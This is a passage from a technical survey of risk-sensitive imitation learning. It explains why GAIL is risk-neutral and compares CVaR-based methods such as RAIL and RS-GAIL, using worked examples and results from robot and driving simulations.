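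In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) apply the entropic risk measure to the scores of single runs. In one example, a robot should explore three rooms evenly, but the passage into the third may damage it beyond repair. A robot that tries the passage sometimes explores all three rooms and sometimes breaks down, while one that avoids it always gets the same middling score. The first robot does better when $\beta$ is small and the second when $\beta$ is large. They also consider imitation, and they describe earlier work on such objectives as risk-neutral because it evaluates a policy by its expected visits.

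GAIL is risk-neutral in a slightly different sense from ordinary reinforcement learning, which minimises a known expected cost. GAIL has no known cost and instead trains a policy to match the expert. If the expert's expected cost is 10 and another policy would achieve 5 by acting differently, GAIL penalises the difference. It may also rank two policies differently when their expected true costs are equal, because one visits more of the same state-action pairs as the expert. GAIL is risk-neutral because it uses only information that determines expected total costs. If two policies have the same expected total cost under every possible cost function, GAIL's measure of mismatch is the same for both, however different their worst runs are.

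### Experts who respond to luck

Lazzati and Metelli give an example of an expert whose returns a Markovian learner cannot reproduce. Each run has three steps. From the first state, the run moves with equal probability to a lucky state, which gives a reward of 1, or an unlucky state, which gives 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. The expert takes the action that gives 0 after the lucky state and the action that gives 1 after the unlucky one, so its return is always 1.

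In the final state, the expert chooses each action half of the time. The Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure therefore chooses between them at random, whatever happened earlier:

| Earlier reward | Final reward | Return | Expert's probability | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

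The learner's return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its mean is 1, like the expert's, but its variance is 1/2 instead of 0.

Other Markovian policies can't remove the spread either. If the policy chooses the final reward of 0 with probability $p$, the variance of its return is $\frac{1}{4} + p(1-p)$. This is at least 1/4 and is largest at $p = 1/2$, the policy that matches the expert's visits. Lazzati and Metelli measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's and the expert's return distributions, which is 1/2 for every $p$.

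The expert in this example behaves more like someone aiming for an exact return than someone who is cautious in the usual sense. It could always choose the final reward of 1 and get a return of 1 or 2, which is never worse than what it gets now.

Ordinary caution can produce the same pattern, though. Suppose that on half of all days, a driver loses 50 minutes on the first part of a journey. At a junction, the driver can then take a main road that always adds 10 minutes, or a shortcut that adds nothing on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth. A driver who worries about the worst 5% of days takes the main road when already late. On the other days the driver takes the shortcut, since the total delay can't exceed 40 minutes. If the state at the junction does not include the time, a Markovian learner with the same occupancy measure takes the shortcut half of the time, whether or not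 it is late:

| Policy | Average delay | Average over worst 5% of days | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| Learner with the same occupancy measure | 32 | 75 | 90 |
| Always the main road | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Always the shortcut | 29 | 90 | 90 |

The learner's average delay is the same as the expert's, but the learner is 90 minutes late on 2.5% of days, and the expert is never that late. Always taking the main road would prevent these long delays but add three minutes on average. GAIL does not produce that policy, because it matches the expert's visits less closely. Lazzati and Metelli note that policies which optimise CVaR generally have to depend on the total so far, so the problem is likely to arise whenever an expert manages risk well and the state omits that total.

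A policy can need memory even to keep track of time. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* considers a task with a single state, where one action continues the run and the other ends it. Suppose a baker checks an oven nine times, leaving the bread in each time, and takes it out at the tenth check. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the state does not include the time, the Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure as the baker's takes the bread out with probability 5.9% at each check. Only about 3% of its runs end at the tenth check. Nearly 6% end at the first, and about 9% last for more than 40 checks.

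The average length is also wrong, at 16.8 checks instead of 10, because the two policies match in discounted visits, which give little weight to the later part of a long run. With Ho and Ermon's discount factor of 0.995, the average falls to 10.2, but the lengths still vary widely.

### Experts without memory

All of these experts use memory. If the expert is instead a stationary Markovian policy, there is a strong argument that GAIL's risk-neutrality is not a defect. Only one such policy can have a given occupancy measure, apart from what it would do in states it never visits, so a Markovian learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly acts as the expert does. In the same environment, it produces the same distribution of trajectories, and therefore the same variance, VaR and CVaR under every cost function. This holds even for a very cautious expert, provided its caution depends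 only on the current state. Ho and Ermon's experts were neural networks that represented stationary Markovian policies.

The objection is correct for exact matches, and Lazzati and Metelli's simulations agree with it. They generated 50 random environments and experts, with two states, two actions and five steps. They then trained two standard imitation methods that produce Markovian policies. One was behavioural cloning. The other, MIMIC-MD, also uses the environment's transition probabilities. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the expert's return distribution and the learner's:

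| Method | Expert with memory, 20 demonstrations | Expert with memory, 10,000 | Markovian expert, 20 | Markovian expert, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

With a Markovian expert, the error nearly disappears as the data grow. When the expert uses memory, the error levels off at about 0.068, and more demonstrations would remove little of that. This is small for returns that can range from 0 to 5, but the experts were random, so they had no particular reason to respond to luck, and Lazzati and Metelli found a larger gap in longer tasks. GAIL was not tested, but it has the same limitation when its policy receives only the current state.

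How much this matters depends on what the state includes. A driving state made up of positions and speeds does not show that the driver was held up earlier, but a language model's state usually includes all the text so far.

The objection also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Suppose 90% of roads are wide and 10% are narrow, and the expert drives fast on wide roads and slowly on narrow ones. The learner's network cannot tell the two apart, so it has to drive fast with the same probability on both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lowest when that probability is about 99.8%. The learner then drives fast on nearly every narrow road, because errors there affect only a tenth of its visits. The objective contains no information about the true cost of either mistake, so the solution is the same whether speeding on a narrow road wastes a little fuel or sometimes kills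 a pedestrian. In the second case, the policy does badly on expected cost as well as in the tail.

### Small mismatches and large losses

Even when the expert is Markovian and the network is large enough, training rarely produces an exact match. Lacotte and colleagues proved that a small remaining mismatch can allow a much larger difference in risk. They measured the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the two occupancy measures, and considered cost functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between state-action pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the largest possible excess of the learner's CVaR over the expert's when $W(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) \le \delta$. Then

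$$\Delta \ge \frac{\delta}{\alpha}$$

The expected costs, by contrast, can differ by at most $\delta$. The largest possible difference in CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is therefore at least 20 times the largest possible difference in expected cost.

A task with a single decision is enough to show this. A safe action costs 10 and a risky one costs 110, and the distance between the two is 100. The expert always chooses the safe action. The learner chooses the risky one with probability 0.02, so the Wasserstein distance is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$:

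| | Expert | Learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The learner's worst 5% of runs consist of the 2% with a cost of 110 and another 3% with a cost of 10, so their average cost is 50. The difference of 40 equals $\delta/\alpha = 2/0.05$.

The factor of $1/\alpha$ comes from concentrating the whole mismatch in the tail. If the average cost may rise by only $\delta$, CVaR rises most when the whole increase falls on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, adding $\delta/\alpha$ to each. Lacotte and colleagues first prove that when two distributions of trajectories are close, their occupancy measures are at least as close. They then apply a known result about how far CVaR can move between two nearby distributions.

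The theorem describes the worst case, not what a typical learner will do. If the learner's cost were 12 on every run, both the mean and the CVaR would be 2 above the expert's. The worst case is hard to rule out by testing. In 50 test runs, the learner has a 36% chance of never taking the risky action, and its average cost over those runs would then match the expert's.

The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance, but the original GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which does not depend on how far apart two actions are. In the example, the divergence is about 0.014, and its maximum is 1.39. If the risky action had a cost of 1,010 instead of 110, the divergence would stay at 0.014, but the difference in CVaR would rise from 40 to 400. A small Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore bounds the difference in CVaR only if the costs are also bounded.

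Keeping the return distributions close would give better protection. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the Wasserstein distance between two return distributions is at most $\delta$, their CVaRs differ by at most $\delta/\alpha$. But two policies can have identical occupancy measures and still have different return distributions, as the late driver and its imitator do.

### Uncertainty about the cost function

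The GAIL objective is risk-neutral even though it includes a maximum over all discriminators, each of which corresponds to a cost function. The maximum picks out the cost function under which the learner performs worst relative to the expert, and Brown and colleagues describe GAIL as optimising for a regularised worst case over possible rewards. This protects the learner against uncertainty about the true cost function but not against bad luck, because the objective still compares expected totals for each candidate cost function. The two drivers with phones have the same expected total under every cost function, so the maximum is the same for both.

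Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), the method that Brown and colleagues introduced, handles uncertainty about the cost function less drastically. Preparing for the worst possible reward can make a robot far too timid. It might, for instance, avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case the patch is lava. Relying on the average reward can make it too bold. BROIL first draws a large sample of reward functions $R$ that are plausible given the demonstrations. It calculates the policy's expected return $J(\pi, R)$ under each one, then chooses the policy that maximises

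$$w\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big] + (1-w)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J(\pi,R)\big]$$

Here CVaR is the probability-weighted average return over the fraction $\alpha$ of sampled reward functions that give the lowest returns. The weight $w$ balances average performance against caution. When the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, solving a linear program over occupancy measures gives the best policy.

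Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its cost is uncertain and could be very high for an old machine. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and used the worst 1%. With $w = 1$, the best policy never replaced parts. With $w = 0$, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth.

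In a second test, a single demonstration on a grid suggested that red squares were undesirable, but it didn't show how undesirable they were. The policy optimized for the average reward took a shortcut through them. When $w$ was small, a version of BROIL that compared each return with the demonstrator's return avoided the red squares. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later developed a version of BROIL that improves a policy by gradient steps.

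BROIL would not help with the risky action in the single-decision task. If the two actions are known to cost 10 and 110, only one cost function is plausible. The learner's expected cost under it is 12, so the CVaR over cost functions is also 12, even though the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is 50. Brown and colleagues distinguish their method from imitation methods that deal with risk from the environment's transitions.

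### Entropy and copied caution

The entropy term in GAIL rewards randomness in the policy's choice of actions, which can make serious accidents more likely, so it is not a form of risk aversion. It is also unrelated to the entropic risk measure, despite the similar name. In the single-decision task, the expert never takes the risky action, but with an entropy weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, the optimal policy under the GAIL objective takes it about 3% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value that Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, the effect is negligible.

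A GAIL learner may also act cautiously because its expert did. If the expert brakes early on icy roads, the discriminator gives early braking a low cost and the learner copies it. Its worst runs may then be as mild as the expert's. But the learner would copy a reckless expert's late braking just as readily.

The difference between copied caution and a real aversion to risk matters in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose a car has drifted onto the shoulder, where the expert never drove, with 100 steps left in the run. It can ease back into the lane over ten steps, or swerve back at once with a 5% chance of spinning off the road for the rest of the run. Let the discriminator's cost be about 0 per step outside the lane and −0.69 per step inside it. Ignoring discounting, the expected total cost is −62.4 for easing back and −65.8 for swerving. Lower is better, so swerving is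 the better choice under GAIL's objective, despite the chance of spinning off the road.

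## Adding a penalty for the worst outcomes

Two methods change GAIL's objective to give a policy's worst runs more weight than they have in the average. Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) penalises the learner's worst runs, while risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL) compares them with the expert's. Both use CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. In this section, $\lambda$ is the weight on CVaR, not on entropy.

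### RAIL

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, ran GAIL policies on two simulated robots, Hopper and Humanoid, and plotted the total costs of 250 runs. Very costly runs were more common for the GAIL policies than for the experts. To make them rarer, Santara and colleagues added a CVaR term to the GAIL objective:

$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)] - H(\pi) + \lambda\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C_D-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

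$C_D$ is the total discounted cost of one run, where the discriminator's output $D$ determines the cost of each step. That cost can be $\log D$ or any other increasing function of $D$. The true cost function is unknown during training, so the "worst" runs are those with the highest $C_D$, which may not be the most harmful.

With $\log D$ as the cost, a walking robot's worst runs are mostly falls because of survival bias. If the discriminator outputs one half throughout and $\gamma = 0.995$, the total discounted cost is −138 for a run of 1,000 steps and −55 for a run that ends in a fall after 100 steps. The extra term therefore penalises falling even when the discriminator can't tell the steps before the fall from the expert's. In a task that should end quickly, the term would penalise success for the same reason.

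The extra variable $\nu$ marks where the tail begins. Its gradient is $\lambda$ times

$$1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(C_D \ge \nu)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$. If 30% of runs have a cost above $\nu$, this expression is −2, and gradient descent raises $\nu$. If only 5% do, the expression is 0.5, and gradient descent lowers $\nu$. $\nu$ settles at the VaR, where exactly 10% of runs have a cost above $\nu$.

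RAIL keeps GAIL's training loop but changes both updates. The policy gradient gains the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max(C_D-\nu,\,0)\,\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

If $\nu = -100$, a run with a total of −130 adds nothing to this term, while a run totaling −40 has three times the influence of one totaling −80. The program makes every action in a tail run less likely, including sensible ones taken long before anything went wrong. GAIL's own gradient is more selective because it weights each action by the costs that follow it.

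The discriminator also gives tail runs more weight. In the objective, a tail run counts $1 + \lambda/\alpha$ times as much as any other run of the learner, or six times as much when $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The published formula for the discriminator's update appears to contain a mistake, which Lacotte and colleagues corrected when they reimplemented RAIL. The gradient of a run's total cost should add up a separate gradient for each step, but Santara and colleagues' derivation multiplies a single gradient by the sum of the discount factors, as if every step visited the same state-action pair.

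Another weakness is that $\nu$ moves slowly. Santara and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and one update per round. When no run's total cost exceeds $\nu$, $\nu$ can fall by at most 0.01 per round, or 5 over the 500 rounds they used for Hopper. Full-length runs can have total costs around −138, so if $\nu$ started near zero, the tail would soon contain only runs that ended almost immediately. The starting value therefore matters a great deal, but *RAIL* does not report it. Lacotte and colleagues avoided the problem by re-estimating the VaR from each batch of runs.

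When $\alpha = 1$, the tail contains every run, so CVaR equals the average. RAIL then reduces to a version of GAIL that gives more weight to the learner's data.

### RS-GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues had proved that a small mismatch in visits can allow a much larger difference in CVaR. Their method aims for a policy with the lowest expected cost whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E})$$

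The program can't solve this directly because it doesn't know the expert's cost function. As in GAIL, it looks instead for the cost function $c$ under which the learner compares worst with the expert. For a given $\lambda$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \max_c\Big\{\mathbb{E}[C^\pi_c] - \mathbb{E}[C^{\pi_E}_c] + \lambda\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi_c) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}_c)\big) - \psi(c)\Big\}$$

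In theory $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint. In practice Lacotte and colleagues tried a few fixed values.

GAIL turns a comparison of costs into a comparison of visits, and RS-GAIL does the same by reweighting runs. CVaR is the highest average cost obtainable by giving each run a weight $\zeta$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$, where the weights average 1. For the worst 5%, the maximum puts a weight of 20 on the worst 5% of runs and 0 on the rest. When the mean and CVaR are combined, each run has the weight

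$$\xi = \frac{1+\lambda\zeta}{1+\lambda}$$

Counting visits with these weights gives a reweighted occupancy measure. Different choices of $\zeta$ give different measures, so each policy has a whole set of them, $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ for the learner and $\mathcal{D}_E$ for the expert. With a penalty $\psi$ modelled on GAIL's, the maximum over cost functions becomes, up to a constant,

$$(1+\lambda)\,\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_\pi}\;\min_{d'\in\mathcal{D}_E}\; D_{JS}(d,d')$$

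This version is called JS-RS-GAIL. For each reweighting of the learner's runs, it finds the best-matching reweighting of the expert's runs, and it scores the learner on the worst of these matches. When $\lambda = 0$, every run has weight 1, so each set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure and the objective is the same as GAIL's. A second version uses the Wasserstein distance.

The two drivers from the previous section show the effect of reweighting. Both spend 2% of their time looking at a phone, but the first does so in scattered seconds and the second throughout 2% of trips. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, reweighting the trips can change the share of time on the phone to anything from 1% to 3.7% for the first driver and from 1% to 21% for the second. If the first driver is the expert, a learner that behaves like the second is penalised because its range extends far above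 the expert's maximum of 3.7%. If the second driver is the expert, a learner that behaves like the first has no penalty because its whole range lies inside the expert's, so RS-GAIL does not require the learner to copy an expert's bad trips.

Lacotte and colleagues rewrite RAIL in the same form, with a slightly different weight on the expert's data:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}_\pi}\; D_{JS}(d,\rho_{\pi_E})$$

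RAIL thus compares the learner's tail with the expert's average. Even an exact copy of the first driver is penalised, because reweighting its trips can give 3.7% while the expert's average is 2%. The penalty pushes the learner to vary less than the expert, even if it then imitates the expert less closely. Santara and colleagues intended this because they wanted to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk. This makes sense for surgery, where nobody wants to reproduce a surgeon's worst days, but less so when runs differ for good reasons, such as a delivery driver's long and short routes, because the penalty also applies to harmless variation.

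Lazzati and Metelli object that the mean and single CVaR used in RS-GAIL capture only a small part of the expert's return distribution.

### RAIL's results on five simulated robots

Santara and colleagues tested RAIL with the pre-trained experts that Ho and Ermon had published, the same numbers of training rounds, and between 18 and 240 demonstrations per task. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which they write as 0.9, and chose $\lambda$ for each task after a coarse search. The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of 50 runs. Costs here are rewards with the sign turned round, so a large negative number is good:

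| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on all five tasks, and lower than the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Its average cost during training fell almost as fast as GAIL's, and sometimes faster. RAIL reduced tail risk even on Reacher, where GAIL's costs had no heavy tail. Santara and colleagues point out that for a normal distribution CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so reducing it helps even when extreme costs are not the problem.

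GAIL did not always have a heavier tail than its expert. On Walker its worst tenth was about 1,050 better than the expert's.

The worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs, and Santara and colleagues give no error bars. Suppose a policy falls on 5% of its runs, with a cost of −1,000 for a fall and −10,000 otherwise. The true average of its worst tenth is −5,500. But a sample of 50 runs has an 8% chance of containing no falls, which gives an estimate of −10,000, and a 10% chance of containing five or more, which gives an estimate of −1,000.

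In a sample of 50 runs, the VaR is the cost of the sixth-worst run, so a single run can change it greatly. If a policy falls in a tenth of its runs, 62% of such samples contain at most five falls, and the VaR is then the cost of a good run. In the other 38%, it is the cost of a fall. Two policies that fall equally often could therefore produce a difference as large as the one on Humanoid, where the VaR was −2,641 for GAIL and −9,252 for RAIL.

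RAIL also had an advantage in tuning, because Santara and colleagues searched for a good $\lambda$ on each task but left GAIL at its original settings.

### Whether GAIL really has heavy tails

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. They were not surprised, because the transitions and rewards in these tasks are deterministic and only the policy adds randomness.

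Ho and Ermon's results also conflict with Santara and colleagues' figures. With the same 240 demonstrations on Humanoid, their GAIL policy averaged a reward of 10,362 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 61. The average of the worst tenth of runs can be at most three standard deviations below the overall average. Ho and Ermon's worst tenth must therefore have averaged a reward of at least 10,178, which is a cost of at most −10,178, while Santara and colleagues report a cost of −1,299.

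The same calculation for the other robots, apart from Reacher, gives the following limits, all written as costs:

| Task | GAIL in *RAIL* | Worst possible for GAIL in 2016 | Expert in *RAIL* | Worst possible for expert in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −1,348 | −3,552 | −2,675 | −3,019 |
| HalfCheetah | −2,221 | −4,554 | −3,357 | −4,146 |
| Walker | −3,359 | −6,068 | −2,311 | −4,180 |
| Humanoid | −1,299 | −10,178 | −4,591 | −4,323 |

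The GAIL figures in *RAIL* are too poor on all four robots to be consistent with the 2016 runs. The expert's figures are also inconsistent with those runs on every robot except Humanoid, although both groups used the same experts. On HalfCheetah, the gap is too large to be explained by an unlucky sample. A tenth of the expert's runs in *RAIL* had a cost of −3,432 or worse, while in 2016 its average cost was −4,463 with a standard deviation of 106. The two groups' test conditions probably differed in some way that neither paper mentions.

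That would not explain why GAIL did so much worse than the expert within *RAIL*, where both presumably faced the same conditions. Bad luck in testing is an unlikely explanation there too, given the plots of 250 test runs for Hopper and Humanoid. It is plausible that training happened to produce poor GAIL policies in these cases. Adversarial training is erratic, and testing one policy many times does not show how other training runs would have turned out.

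Lacotte and colleagues' point about determinism doesn't rule out heavy tails, because a policy that chooses its actions at random can still trip. The Humanoid expert had a standard deviation of 1,751 in a deterministic task, and Ho and Ermon's GAIL policy for Walker, trained on four demonstrations, averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. GAIL policies can therefore have bad tails in these tasks, particularly when demonstrations are scarce. But the evidence doesn't show that heavy tails are a general feature of GAIL when demonstrations are plentiful.

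### Tests with added noise

To make risk matter more, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks. In CartPole, pushes to the right always had the normal force, but one in five pushes to the left had its force multiplied by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, the policy swings up a pendulum by choosing among five levels of torque. One time in five, the torque was multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 4, so strong torques were the riskiest. The experts for both tasks came from an algorithm that accounts for CVaR.

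For Hopper and Walker, the noise was in the cost. Lacotte and colleagues trained an ordinary expert, recorded 500 of its runs and sorted the state-action pairs into 15 clusters. On Hopper they then multiplied the cost of each step by

$$\frac{|Z|}{0.2+\sqrt{w}}$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution and $w$ is the share of the expert's pairs in the nearest cluster. The denominator makes the factor 1.4 times $|Z|$ in a cluster with a quarter of the expert's pairs, and 3.3 times $|Z|$ in one with a hundredth. Walker used a similar formula.

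This design makes the noise smallest wherever the expert went, so the expert looks cautious in hindsight. Simply copying where it went is then a good way to avoid risk, which should help ordinary GAIL. The multiplier also raises the average reward in rarely visited regions, because most steps on Hopper earn a reward. The CartPole and Pendulum tests are closer to real risk, where an action has uncertain consequences.

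Each method had 100 expert trajectories and 10 training runs with different random seeds. RAIL and JS-RS-GAIL started with 100 rounds of ordinary GAIL, because methods that optimise CVaR from scratch tend to get stuck. At the end of training, Lacotte and colleagues tested each of the last 100 policies on 300 runs and averaged the results. CVaR covers the worst 30% of runs, so each policy's figure rests on 90 runs instead of five. Lower costs are better, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals:

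| Task and measure | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | JS-RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, mean | −333 | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −319 ± 3 |
| CartPole, CVaR | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum, mean | 162 | 907 ± 41 | 1,150 ± 81 | 908 ± 89 |
| Pendulum, CVaR | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper, mean | −6,096 | −5,428 ± 191 | −5,638 ± 220 | −5,622 ± 198 |
| Hopper, CVaR | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
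| Walker, mean | −7,651 | −6,542 ± 252 | −6,894 ± 241 | −6,921 ± 230 |
| Walker, CVaR | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

CartPole is the clearest example of a good average with a bad tail. GAIL closed 88% of the gap between a random policy and the expert in mean cost, but only 37% in CVaR. JS-RS-GAIL closed 96% of the gap in mean cost and 71% in CVaR. Its CVaR interval does not overlap with GAIL's or RAIL's, while RAIL's just touches GAIL's.

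The results on the other tasks are less convincing. On Hopper, all the intervals overlapped. On Walker, both risk-sensitive methods had a better tail than GAIL, but they did not clearly differ from each other. On Pendulum, every method was far from the expert, and RAIL's mean cost was clearly worse than GAIL's, while its tail was no better. This shows that a CVaR term can damage average performance.

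Lacotte and colleagues also averaged only the ten best of the last 100 policies, choosing them separately for each measure. On CartPole, GAIL's CVaR then improved from −109 to −258, better than RAIL's −229 and close to JS-RS-GAIL's −278. So GAIL's training produced policies with low tail costs but did not settle on them, and much of its poor average came from instability late in training. Picking out the good policies might make a risk term unnecessary, but it requires the true cost, which an imitation learner doesn't have.

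On Walker, the same selection gave JS-RS-GAIL a clear lead over RAIL, with a CVaR of −6,451 against −6,172. Apart from CartPole, this is the best evidence that comparing the learner's tail with the expert's tail works better than comparing it with the expert's average. The risk term was small, however. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the discriminator weighted a tail run only 1.17 times as much as a run outside the tail, compared with 2.67 times on CartPole, where $\lambda$ was 0.5.

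The Wasserstein version did worse. On CartPole its CVaR was −59 ± 27, compared with −30 ± 14 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect the cause was weight clipping, which they used to keep the discriminator smooth. Clipping the weights to a narrow range leaves a small network with little ability to represent cost functions.

### Why tails need more data

Every trajectory helps to estimate an average, but only those in the tail help to estimate CVaR directly. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert trajectories, so the worst 30% contains 30 of them. Getting 30 from the worst 5% would take 600 trajectories. Ho and Ermon often trained with only four, so the worst 30% would be about one trajectory.

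Tail risk is harder to estimate when the worst outcomes are rare. If an expert has a serious accident on 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 demonstrations contain none. RS-GAIL would then underestimate the expert's risk and hold the learner to too strict a standard. A small sample of the learner's own runs can also miss rare accidents, making a dangerous policy look safe.

RAIL does not need to estimate the expert's tail, which helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it still has to estimate the learner's tail in every round. With 50,000 steps per round and 1,000 steps per run, a batch contains 50 runs, and about the worst five determine the CVaR part of the policy gradient.

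There are ways to learn about the tail from runs outside it, such as sampling bad outcomes more often and correcting for this afterwards. Lacotte and colleagues did not use them, and they describe the problem as open.

### Collisions in driving

Driving is a more natural test, because collisions are rare, harmful and easy to count. We can assign a run a cost of 1 if it includes a collision and 0 otherwise. If the collision rate $p$ is below $\alpha$, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so the collision rate determines the CVaR for a given $\alpha$.

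A GAIL learner that matched human drivers' visits exactly would also match their collision rate, as long as the state records collisions. But a small mismatch hardly affects the objective. Suppose people never collide in the recordings and the learner collides at the end of 1% of its 100-step runs. Then only about one step in 10,000 is a collision, which adds about 0.00007 to a Jensen-Shannon divergence that can be as large as 1.39. A slight error in typical steering could easily add more.

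Kuefler and colleagues nevertheless found that GAIL drivers were comparatively safe. They simulated 1,000 ten-second highway scenes 20 times each. GAIL had lower collision and off-road rates than any other method except a rule-based controller, and did much better than cloning. It also rarely braked hard, and did so less often than the human drivers. The simulator exaggerated collisions because the surrounding cars mostly followed their recorded paths. Even the rule-based controller, which should never collide, collided about as often as the GAIL driver with memory.

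Survival bias may have helped keep the collision rate low, because Kuefler and colleagues used the always-positive reward and ended each run when the car collided or left the road.

Other comparisons are less favourable to GAIL. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) simulated 20 vehicles for five seconds in congested traffic. Collisions, off-road driving and hard braking kept accumulating with GAIL, while models based on a standard car-following rule had none. *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (2023) compared GAIL with several other methods on 60 recorded drives. A cloned model had the fewest collisions and came closest to human speed, while GAIL averaged 123 km/h, faster than the people it was imitating.

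In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) trained a GAIL-type planner on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Its overall performance came close to that of the human drivers, but the researchers warn that average results over a large dataset can hide failures in rare, hard situations. They therefore trained a classifier to find scenes likely to lead to a collision or a near miss.

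*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of classifier to sort test scenes by difficulty. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or left the road within ten seconds. Both a cloned driver and a GAIL-type driver failed substantially more often in the harder scenes. Lu and colleagues then combined cloning with reinforcement learning on a simple reward that penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The combined method reduced failures in the hardest scenes by over 38% compared with imitation alone, and its failure rate varied least with difficulty. The experiment doesn't show how much the same reward would help GAIL, because it combined the reward with cloning.

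*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) tests a method called reward augmented imitation learning, which penalizes dangerous driving. It is also abbreviated RAIL, but it doesn't use CVaR. It adds a fixed penalty $R$ when a simulated car collides or leaves the road and $R/2$ when it brakes harder than 3 m/s². In a gentler version, the penalties for leaving the road and for hard braking increase gradually as the car nears the limit. All three kinds of event were much less common than under the same multi-car version of GAIL without penalties. The cars also followed the recorded human trajectories more closely.

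These penalties enter the objective as ordinary expected costs, so the method is still risk-neutral. They work because someone has specified which events to avoid and penalized them. Where that is possible, it is simpler than estimating a tail and needs fewer runs, since every collision is used, not just those in the worst tenth of runs. CVaR is more useful when nobody can list the bad outcomes in advance, or when harm comes from many small costs that add up in the same run.

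*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared eight driver models on a simulated three-lane highway. Three neural-network models crashed and left the road far more often than the rule-based ones. None of the three is a GAIL model, so the result does not show how GAIL's worst outcomes compare.

Newer methods also apply CVaR to known costs. *RAMAC* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset that includes rewards, and combines a CVaR term with a cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) starts from a set of states that a person has defined as safe. It requires the CVaR of the distance outside this set to be zero or less, which guarantees that the system stays inside with at least the chosen probability. Unlike RAIL's penalty, which applies throughout training, this penalty applies only when the policy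 violates the requirement, for instance because the demonstrations came from different conditions.

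## Matching the whole distribution of returns

RAIL and RS-GAIL add the CVaR at a chosen level to an objective built on averages. In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed matching the expert's whole return distribution instead. Returns are total rewards, so higher is better, and CVaR is now the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

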